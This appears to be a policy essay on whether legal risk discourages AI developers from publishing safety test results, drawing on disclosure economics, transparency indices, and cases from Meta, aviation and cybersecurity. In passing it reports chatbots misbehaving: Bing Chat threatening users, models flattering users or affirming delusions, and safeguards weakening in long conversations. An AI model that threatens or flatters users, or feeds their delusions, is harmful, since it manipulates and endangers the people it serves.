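In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist with a poor product will reveal its quality.

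The same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose every developer has measured the safety of its model, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers pay 100 times the safety score they expect. If all the developers stay silent, customers expect 0.5 and pay 50. A developer that scored 0.8 could charge 80 by publishing its score, and every other developer above 0.5 would also gain by publishing. Customers then realise that the silent developers scored 0.25 on average, so they pay only 25 for those models, and everyone above 0.25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

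*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, provided that communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Those conditions are hard to meet. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from healthcare, education, finance and other markets, and found that unravelling often doesn't happen.

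### A legal cost of publishing

One reason to stay silent is that disclosure can be expensive, as the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Economists usually apply his argument to secrets that would help competitors, but it also applies to information that could help someone sue the company.

Let c be the expected legal cost that publishing a result adds. The man with the stroke could sue over his chat log anyway, so c is only what the 2% sentence adds to the developer's expected losses.

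Developers with safe models will still publish, while those below some threshold t will stay silent. The silent developers have an average score of t/2, so customers pay 50t for their models. A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

100t − c = 50t, so t = c/50

If c is 0, developers withhold nothing. If c is 10, t is 0.2, and developers hide the worst 20% of results. If c is 50 or more, nobody publishes. Customers still pay the right price on average. When c is 10, for example, they pay 10 for a silent developer's model, which is the average value of those models. But they can't tell a model that scored 0.19 from one that scored 0.01.

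Assuming a fixed cost probably understates the problem, because a bad result is more useful to an opponent than a good one. If the cost of publishing instead falls steadily from 20 for the worst possible model to zero for a perfect one, the average across all models is still 10, but developers now withhold the worst 29% of results.

### A penalty for silence

Silence can be expensive too. If it brings an expected penalty p, a silent developer earns 50t − p, and the threshold becomes

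t = (c − p)/50

With c at 10 and p at 6, developers withhold only 8% of results. Once p reaches 10, they withhold nothing.

An expected penalty of 6 could be a 12% chance of losing 50. A plaintiff might find the hidden result in discovery and show it to the jury. A state might sue over the omission, as eight states have sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to disclose known risks. A business customer might refuse to buy a model without test results. If whistleblowers or outside testers raised the chance of exposure from 12% to 20%, the expected penalty, p, would rise to 10, and the developer would no longer gain by hiding results.

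Lawsuits can therefore discourage or encourage disclosure. Quoting a published test result against a developer raises c for other developers, while exposing a hidden result raises p. The overall effect depends on the difference between c and p, and nobody has measured either for an AI company.

A severe penalty for omissions may also produce disclosures that are too long to be useful. Grossman made this argument about the duty to tell investors every material fact. After something goes wrong, buyers can always claim that the seller left out a relevant fact and search its records for evidence. To protect itself, the seller discloses so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. Grossman offered no data on how often this happens. He also told readers to treat his preference for no disclosure law with "extreme caution", because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

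Milgrom's work suggests that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, a seller will report the most favourable ones. A developer with 40 test results could do the same by publishing them all in a long system card and mentioning only the best five in its launch announcement.

### Doubt about whether a result exists

Even if publication costs nothing, a developer can hide a bad result when customers don't know whether it ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this doubt to explain why managers sometimes withhold information even when disclosing it would do their company no commercial harm.

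Suppose that three quarters of developers have tested their models and the rest have not. The tested developers then publish any score above one third and hide the others. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their models average 0.5. The other half are hiding scores that average one sixth. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect a safety level of one third from any silent developer, and no developer with a score below that gains by publishing.

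The untested developers lose from this, because customers pay 33 for models that are worth 50 on average, so they would like to prove that they have nothing to hide. But *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that a private auditor could not certify this, since it has no reliable way to discover what a company knows. A government is better placed because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. Even so, it is hard to prove that a result doesn't exist, and the court in the Workday case took the company's word for it.

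### Whether to run the test

Now suppose that a developer can choose whether to test its model, and that customers will pay 50 if it publishes nothing. If it tests and may hide a bad result, it will publish any score above 0.5 and otherwise sell the model for 50. Half the time it earns 50, and half the time it earns 75 on average, so its expected revenue is 62.5. Testing is therefore worth up to 12.5 to the developer.

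If the developer has to publish every result, its expected revenue from testing is the average of all possible scores, which is 50. It can expect the same revenue without testing, so even a cheap test isn't worth running. If a law required publication in order to reveal bad results, the developer would therefore not test, and the public would get no results.

But customers don't necessarily lose anything when developers stop running these tests. The developer's gain of 12.5 comes entirely from selling bad models at an average price. Half the time, it charges 50 for a model that is worth 25 on average. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. He distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is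 being sold from mere foreknowledge. The test in this example provides only foreknowledge, because the model is equally safe whether or not anyone tests it.

Polinsky and Shavell's later model is more realistic, because customers value the product differently and the company can change its price after a test. In this model, testing remains worthwhile even if the company must publish the result. For example, suppose that 100 customers value a product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, that it costs nothing to make, and that it is equally likely to be harmless or to do every buyer 40 worth of harm. Without a test, customers expect harm of 20. The company's best price is 40, at which 40 people buy, for a profit of 1,600. With a published test, its best price is 50 if the product is harmless, for a profit of 2,500, and 30 if it isn't, for a profit of 900. The average profit is 1,700, so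 the company would pay up to 100 for the test.

Society would gain 200 from the same test, because customers could better decide whether to buy. Polinsky and Shavell show that the company always gets exactly half of the benefit when demand is a straight line, as it is here. A company that has to publish every result will therefore tend to test too little, and letting it hide bad results can correct this by making tests more profitable.

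They conclude that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple way to say when. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more published good news, which persuades people to buy products that are safe enough for them. This benefit is real but fairly modest if the main worry is that dangerous models will reach the public. The analysis also assumes that all the harm falls on buyers. Jane Doe, who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions, was not harmed as a customer, and the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not be either.

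### What lawsuits do to testing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, publishing a result doesn't make a lawsuit more expensive. Adding the legal cost and penalty from the earlier examples to their model changes the developer's reasons for testing. The table assumes customers still pay 50 for an AI model without a published result. The last column shows the most the developer would pay for a test.

| Rule | Expected revenue with a test | Revenue without a test | Value of testing |
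|---|---|---|---|
| May hide results; no legal costs | 62.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| May hide results; publishing costs 10 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| As above, plus a penalty of 6 for hiding a result | 54.6 | 50 | 4.6 |
| As above, but the penalty also applies to developers that never tested | 54.6 | 44 | 10.6 |
| Must publish every result; no legal costs | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Must publish every result; publishing costs 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

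The last row is the most worrying. If a developer must publish every result and opponents will use the results against it, the developer loses 10 by running even a free test.

In the two rows with penalties, the value of testing depends on who can be punished. If only companies that hide results can be punished, not testing becomes safer, and the value of testing falls from 8 to 4.6. If companies can also be punished for failing to test, the value rises to 10.6. Negligence law already punishes some failures to test, but a plaintiff may need evidence from rivals that ran the test. A company that hasn't tested is therefore safest when none of its competitors have either.

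### What can make testing worthwhile

The conflict between testing and publishing disappears if a law compels both. Polinsky and Shavell say that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies test. In practice, regulators don't know enough to do so. When they wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for flame resistance but not for toxic smoke. A rule for chatbots could easily have the same weakness. If it had required only single-question tests on self-harm, GPT-4o would have scored 100%, and OpenAI would have had no duty to run the longer tests in which the model scored 73.5%.

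Testing also pays when the developer can use the result to improve its product. Suppose a developer can raise the score of any model below 0.5 to 0.5. Its expected revenue is then 62.5 before the cost of repairs, even if it has to publish the score of every model it sells. It would have earned the same by hiding bad results, but now customers get the safety they pay for. Polinsky and Shavell leave this possibility out, because companies in their model choose how much care to take before they learn about the risk. AI developers often can retrain a model or add a filter before release, so a duty to publish would probably discourage testing less than their model predicts. The duty would discourage testing more for problems that nobody knows how to fix.

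Users can sometimes reduce a risk themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this gives companies an extra reason to test and disclose, since a product is worth more to people who know how to use it safely. A developer that finds that its safeguards weaken in long conversations could tell users to start new ones, but this advice probably wouldn't do much to protect a suicidal teenager.

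A test is also worth more to a developer when customers expect developers to have tested. In the example where three quarters of developers had tested, customers paid only 33 for a model without a published score. At that price, a test that the developer may hide is worth 22 instead of 12.5, because staying silent earns the developer less. If customers assumed that every developer had tested, they would pay nothing for a silent developer's model, and the test would be worth 50. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) describes a similar pattern among parties to a contract, who tend to gather as much information as others expect of them. Either testing or not testing can therefore become a self-sustaining habit.

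Customers may be suspicious of a company that runs no tests, even if it would have to publish the results, because its engineers usually have some idea of what the tests would show. A developer that has watched its model flatter users throughout training has more reason than most to avoid a test for flattery. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a duty to disclose produces the best possible outcome when buyers and sellers are equally informed before the seller investigates, but not when the seller already knows more.

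### Do AI customers read the results?

Most people who use a chatbot have never opened a system card. Suppose that only a fraction r of customers learn about published results, and everyone else pays 50 whatever the developer does. The threshold becomes

t = (c − p)/(50r)

With a legal cost of 10 and no penalty, developers withhold 20% of results if all customers are informed, 40% if half are, and 100% if only a fifth are. Publishing earns a good developer little when few people notice, but a single opponent who reads the card can still impose the whole legal cost.

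However, people can learn what a card says without reading it. Bloggers found the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and publicised it within hours. Businesses that build products on a model, which may account for much of a developer's revenue, also have engineers who can read its card. Critics who publicise results therefore raise both r and c, and may help disclosure more than they harm it if they report good results as well as bad ones, though they have less reason to report the good ones.

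### Can anyone check them?

Grossman's argument applies to claims that buyers can verify, such as the weight of a diamond, but not to a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. A statement that a model affirmed delusions in 20 of 1,000 test conversations is somewhere in between. It is precise, but outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts and the grading instructions, and a different set of prompts could give a very different number.

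Independent testers can help. Dranove and Jin note that outside certifiers measure products on a common scale, which lets customers compare them, though a certifier with financial ties to the seller has a conflict of interest. Some AI developers already invite outside reviewers such as METR. Their reviews make individual results more credible, but customers still don't have a standard set of scores that every developer reports.

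Without such a set, customers may not notice that anything is missing. An apple buyer knows to ask how many apples are in the box, but before August 2025 few parents would have known to ask for ChatGPT's self-harm score in long conversations. Grossman recognised this problem in a footnote about houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about. He thought disclosure laws were presumably meant to solve it.

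He also proposed warranties for products whose quality is hard to verify. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If a seller won't offer full compensation for breakdowns, buyers can infer that it expects many of them. Polinsky and Shavell similarly find that if companies must always compensate customers for harm, customers don't need to know the risk when deciding whether to buy, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. AI is far from meeting these conditions. The man with the stroke would have trouble proving that the chatbot caused it, so a promise to compensate him would be much harder to enforce than a car warranty.

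### Do rivals have to publish too?

Suppose two developers have equally safe models, both with scores of 0.4. One is required by law to publish its score and earns 40 minus 10 in legal costs, or 30. The other isn't covered by the law and stays silent. If customers assume its model is average, it earns 50, so the rule leaves it 20 ahead of a competitor whose model is just as safe.

The results can also affect rivals directly. Polinsky and Shavell rule this out by assuming that every company makes a different product. AI models are similar enough that OpenAI's admission about long conversations should make readers wonder about other chatbots, but a careless reader might conclude that only ChatGPT has the problem and switch to a competitor that has never tested for it. That competitor would gain customers and also learn what to test for.

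If every developer had to run the same test and publish the result, this advantage would disappear. Customers could compare the scores, and a missing score would mean the company had broken the law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose similar duties on the largest developers for catastrophic risks, but neither law requires them to test how often a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions.

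## Whether companies disclosed less afterwards

The threshold model predicts that companies will withhold more of their bad results when opponents can use those results in court. Some companies did publish less, or write less down, after a lawsuit or a leak, but most of them also had other reasons to do so, such as competition.

### Training data after the copyright suits

When Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, its researchers listed the sources of the training data in a paper. One source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. On 7 July the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the list as evidence that it had copied their books. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2, with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

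This looks like a chilling effect, but Meta had other reasons to be vague. It had licensed the first model only for research, whereas businesses could build products on Llama 2, so details of how the model was made had become more valuable to rivals. Eleven days is also a short time to change a company's policy. But Meta could have deleted a list in minutes, and its lawyers could have seen the case coming, because artists had sued the makers of image generators that January.

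OpenAI had already withheld the same kind of information about GPT-4 in March 2023, before any book author had sued it. Its technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Those may have been the real reasons, but a company that feared copyright suits would be unlikely to say so, and four months earlier programmers had sued OpenAI over its use of their code.

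The Kadrey lawsuit produced better evidence of a motive. In an internal email about a later model, Llama 3, a Meta product manager discussed training on LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and listed steps to reduce the risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen. The email shows that someone at Meta regarded silence as legal protection, which the dates alone could not establish.

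The problem is probably smaller for safety disclosures than for copyright, though. Authors can learn from a list of training books that they have a claim they might otherwise never have discovered. Safety disclosures rarely reveal claims in this way; the Raines, for example, found theirs in their son's chat logs.

Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. xAI sued as the law took effect, arguing that it unconstitutionally compels speech (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech, because they help the public compare models on the market. But he applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures, based on whether a law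 demands more than it needs to. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI's appeal was still pending in late June.

Sokhansanj and Arnold expect courts to be more likely to uphold laws that require companies to disclose facts, such as the sources of training data, than laws that require judgements, such as an assessment of bias. If they are right, a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk could be harder to defend than AB 2013. If xAI won, disclosure of training data would become voluntary again, and the history of Llama suggests that companies being sued by authors would then disclose very little.

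### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers many more companies and topics. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data or tests its model for risks before release. Two researchers mark each answer independently, and the company can then dispute its marks or supply more information. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported an average of 40.69.

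Much of that last drop may come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others harder. They also scored a different set of companies, adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, often with information they had never published before. In 2025 only seven of the 13 did. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those six scored about half as much on average as the seven that submitted their own.

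Six companies have appeared in every edition, which removes one of these problems.

| Company | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| **Average** | **36** | **43** | **+7** |

All six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but as a group they still scored higher than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom over the two years. Both were facing copyright suits by 2025, which is consistent with lawsuits discouraging disclosure. But Anthropic was also facing copyright suits, one of which it settled for $1.5 billion, and its score rose ten points over the same period.

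The items that companies stopped disclosing are more informative than the totals. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data or the energy it had used. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft as its computing provider, and wrote less about how it catches people who misuse its models. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used, and released Llama 4 without a technical report or the list of risky behaviour it had published for Llama 2. A plaintiff would probably have little use for the name of a computing provider. A competitor could learn from several of these items, and a campaigner could use the energy figures.

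The companies mostly cited competition. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google mentioned trade secrets, the risk of attackers tampering with training data, and the lack of a standard way to measure environmental impact. No company seems to have cited lawsuits, but, as with GPT-4, it would have been odd to give that reason in writing.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could bring more suits from people those risks harm. They did not test either idea, and some of their results do not fit easily with the view that lawsuits reduce disclosure. Companies were already secretive about training data in 2023, when most of the copyright suits were new or not yet filed. IBM, which operates under the same laws as its American rivals, answered every question about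 data, computing power and other inputs in 2025. It sells mainly to businesses, and the researchers think such customers demand more information.

A different gap in the scores looks more like a result of fear of liability. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Marketing could explain this just as well, since companies can use a high mathematics score to sell a model, but not a high score for dangerous advice.

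The index is little help in judging whether lawsuits that quote system cards led companies to disclose less. For OpenAI, the researchers scored o3, which was released in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, so any effect of that case could appear only in a later edition.

### Do longer documents contain more?

System cards grew longer while these scores fell. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was 120 pages long, and its card for Claude Fable 5 a year later was 319. Some of the added length is real information, including topics that earlier cards barely touched, such as sabotage by the model. Critics used a single paragraph of the Fable 5 card to get Anthropic to change the product.

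But a developer can write at length about a test without giving outsiders what they need to repeat it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is an attempt to collect test results for 5,816 models in a common format. In 180 cases, it had results from both the developer and an outsider for the same model and test. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, and the outsiders supplied only 16.6% of them. These figures cover all kinds of published results, so they don't prove that the longest system cards have the same fault.

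*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in the cards for models that anyone can download. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it or what went wrong. Lawyers like this kind of boilerplate because it gives a broad warning without admitting any specific problem. A small team may also write it because they have run no safety tests.

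In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and looked for changes over time. Each report was scored from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside studies, though the comparison favours the outside studies because outside researchers chose which topics to write about. The trend within individual companies is more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest one. Across the industry, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

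The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, and promised them anonymity. One said that companies report nothing on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that the company played down bias "given the current political climate", and that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, directly affect the business, or are required by regulation. These admissions suggest that fear of criticism leads companies to publish less, but ten people can't represent an industry, and the critics they had in mind seem to have been politicians and the public more than plaintiffs.

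Fear of damage to their reputation can also lead companies to disclose more. Developers reported on hate speech and other sensitive content more consistently than on any other topic, and interviewees said companies test for it heavily because an offensive answer would damage their reputation. Users will see offensive answers whether or not the company has tested for them, whereas a company can avoid embarrassment over the carbon emissions from training, which users won't see, by not reporting them.

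### Promises that get weaker

Safety frameworks contain commitments as well as information, and developers can revise both. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the commitments in successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, across 12 revisions. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so weakening accounted for a little under half of all changes.

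Most readers would have missed many of these changes. When developers published explanations of their revisions, the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the changes and gave no hint of 30%. Explanations were more likely to omit a weakening than a strengthening. Zhu used language models for much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

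Some of the details that were removed are ones an opponent would want. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. A watchdog could have checked the company's own results against the doubling, but would struggle to prove that a model had crossed the vaguer threshold.

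If fear of enforcement led companies to weaken their commitments, the weakening should have sped up after January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. Instead, among the revisions that came with an explanation, the share of weakenings fell from 78% before that date to 72% after it. This is thin evidence against a chilling effect, because there were only eight revisions to compare and developers could see the law coming. Developers may have weakened their commitments because they found their early promises unworkable, or because they didn't want to keep promises their rivals had never made. Amodei gave the first kind of reason when he defended Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility.

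### Meta's research on its own users

Meta's experience with social media is the fullest example of a company being punished for what it knew. Its quarterly reports on how well it enforced its content rules included estimates of how often people saw content that broke them. In October 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta, alleging among other things that these reports misled the public because Meta's internal surveys showed that harmful experiences were far more common than those estimates suggested.

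Both sets of figures could be accurate. Suppose one post in 2,000 shows self-harm, and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If harmful posts are spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one that week is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 39%. A company could accurately report "0.05% of views", but a parent would rather know the 39% figure. The states were therefore attacking Meta's choice of which true figure to publish. Meta could answer that criticism by publishing both figures or by ending the survey.

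Meta's internal research started to become public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of pages of documents. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers who had studied its virtual reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that after the leak Meta's lawyers had begun to screen and restrict research on harm to children. Meta rejected their account and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in the division that makes those products.

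A count of approved studies doesn't show what the researchers were allowed to ask or write. The following month, Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine discussions between lawyers and clients, and denied that anyone had deleted findings.

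In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million (Harvard University, 2026). In the same week a jury in Los Angeles awarded $3 million to a 20-year-old woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over addictive design. Jurors in both cases saw internal emails, survey results and research findings (Eberly, *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*). The CNBC journalist Jonathan Vanian wrote that the researchers' work "can become a liability" (quoted in Currier, 2026).

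The verdicts also at least began to make companies more accountable. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that companies were reconsidering children's safety, especially features such as age checks. More than 1,000 similar complaints were pending. A company facing such complaints has good reason both to make its product safer and to stop its researchers from writing memos about the danger.

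Layoffs and fear of leaks could also explain the restrictions on research. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, and it would have limited access to internal documents after the leak even if nobody had sued it. But neither explains why lawyers would advise on the content of findings. Of the companies discussed here, Meta comes closest to a documented chilling effect, but the effect was on internal research, and Meta kept publishing its enforcement reports after the states sued over them.

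### Investigations that leave no report

Companies that suffer a cyberattack have gone further, and often let their lawyers run the whole investigation. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this practice in "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023), through more than 60 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. US courts often protect a company's communications with its lawyers, and material prepared for a lawsuit, from disclosure. So a lawyer, rather than the company, hires the technical investigators, hoping that their findings will be protected too.

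The protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million people, even though a law firm had arranged the investigation. The safest course for a lawyer is therefore to make sure there is little to hand over. Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to write a full report, recommend improvements, or talk directly to the client's technical staff. Insurers and the company's own engineers might get no written findings.

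This is worse than ordinary secrecy, because the company itself may not learn how to prevent the next attack. A recommendation such as "replace this server" would help the engineers, but after a second breach it would also show that the company had ignored the advice.

Interviews are a good way to discover this practice because the documents that might reveal it are confidential or don't exist. But interviews can't show how common it is, or whether the companies had more breaches as a result. Investigators may also exaggerate the lawyers' influence, because lawyers have taken over part of their job. Still, the people interviewed said they left findings out of writing to keep them from plaintiffs, so we don't have to infer the cause from the timing.

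An insurer that pays for damage wants to know what caused it, whereas the company's lawyers would prefer that no report exist. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent. A company that needs the money might then have to write one.

Lawyers also give more general advice about what employees should write. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Regulators published a 2008 GM training presentation that told employees to avoid dozens of words, including "defect" and "deathtrap". Some of this advice was reasonable, since calling a minor fault a "deathtrap" would mislead colleagues as well as a jury. But employees who can't use the word "defect" will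 find it difficult to report defects.

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. Several employees told him that they had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Such a belief can spread without anyone giving an order, and it leaves no document for a researcher to find. The same could happen at an AI company if a few engineers saw a colleague's message read aloud in court and started making their comments in person instead.

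### Gaps that opponents did not cause

Companies also stay silent when nobody has used a disclosure against them. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes became hostile and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper attributes this simply to public relations. The screenshots had already spread widely, and a report would have prolonged the story.

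In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, identified the model as Mythos 5.1 and reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

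The public explanations for this were about which government goes first, and nobody mentioned lawsuits or critics, though it could easily be counted as a chilling effect. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until US officials had checked them. The reason it gave was "Because they're American companies". On 12 October the British government announced that its institute would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited close work with the United States (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

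### What happened after the Raines sued

OpenAI kept publishing safety results about suicide and mental health after the Raines quoted its system card, which is the most relevant evidence so far on whether lawsuits quickly make developers disclose less. In October 2025, two months after the family sued, it published an addendum to the same card with new test results on sensitive conversations. It also estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Wan and colleagues noted that OpenAI was now disclosing significantly more than Anthropic about its product's effects on mental health.

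OpenAI had its own reasons to publish the addendum, which showed that its newly updated model did better than the old one. The lawsuit had also made the danger public, so silence would have looked like concealment. Similarly, some companies that had been sued began to warn investors about bad earnings earlier than before. OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence of how companies handle weaknesses that nobody outside has noticed, because staying silent about those is much less risky.

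The evidence that lawsuits have reduced voluntary safety disclosure by AI developers is weak. No known email shows an AI company removing a safety result from a system card because a plaintiff might quote it, and no study has compared developers' system cards before and after a lawsuit. The evidence that legal risk affects internal records is much stronger, because people involved at Meta and in breach investigations have described what lawyers told them to do. This matters for system cards too, since developers can't publish findings that their researchers never wrote down.

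Researchers could do a better study by recording, from every system card since 2023, which results on self-harm, delusions and dependence each developer reported, and in how much detail. They could then check whether OpenAI's reporting changed after August 2025 differently from that of rivals who were sued less often. This would still miss tests that a developer decided not to run. To find those, someone would have to interview the developers' researchers and lawyers, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods did for cyberattacks.

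## Legal protections for candid safety reporting

If engineers avoid writing down findings because plaintiffs may read them, a legislature could limit how plaintiffs can use those findings. Courts already exclude most evidence of repairs made after an accident, and since 1995 a safe harbor has shielded companies' forecasts from investor lawsuits. US law goes further for air crashes, hospital errors and pollution audits by protecting what people write about their own failures.

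Some of these laws bar the use of a document in court, but the plaintiff may still read it and look for other proof of what it describes. An evidentiary privilege usually keeps the plaintiff from seeing the document at all. An immunity protects the person who reports a mistake from punishment.

| Protection | What it covers | Against whom | What an injured person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on accident reports | Federal investigators' conclusions, including the probable cause | Anyone suing for damages over the accident | An official finding to show the jury |
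| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity, and freedom from fines and suspensions | The aviation regulator | Very little, except the reporter's name |
| Patient Safety Act of 2005 | Analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations | Patients, the public and most courts | The hospital's own account of what went wrong |
| State environmental-audit laws | Audit reports and, in some states, freedom from fines | Regulators and often private plaintiffs | The audit, and some of the deterrent effect of fines |
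| Apology laws | Doctors' expressions of sympathy and, in some states, admissions of fault | Patients | The use of an apology as evidence |
| University of Michigan programme | Nothing beyond the usual rules for settlement talks | Nobody | The right to sue, if the patient accepts an offer |

### Conclusions that juries don't see

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air crashes in the United States. Federal law bars the use of any part of its report on an accident as evidence in a damages suit over that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban only to the report in which its members state their conclusions. Its investigators' factual reports are admissible, and the investigators can testify about what they found but not about their opinions. A victim's family can therefore use the NTSB's findings to prove that a bolt had cracked, but must hire an expert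 to argue that the crack caused the crash.

The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation because their engineers know the aircraft best, but the NTSB doesn't allow their lawyers to join. Around 2000, researchers at the policy institute RAND warned that companies facing enormous claims might still try to steer the findings. The bar on using the report in court doesn't remove that temptation, because the jury will still hear the facts that investigators collect.

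Nobody has compared crash investigations with and without this rule. Flying has become much safer since Congress passed an early version in 1938, but engines, radar and pilot training have also improved. The better argument for the rule is that it takes little from victims. They still get the facts at public expense and lose only the investigators' conclusion, and they can pay someone else to reach one.

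### Immunity for people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and it applies only if the violation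 was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people trust it. That figure doesn't show how common any problem is, because pilots have more reason to report mistakes they think the FAA will notice.

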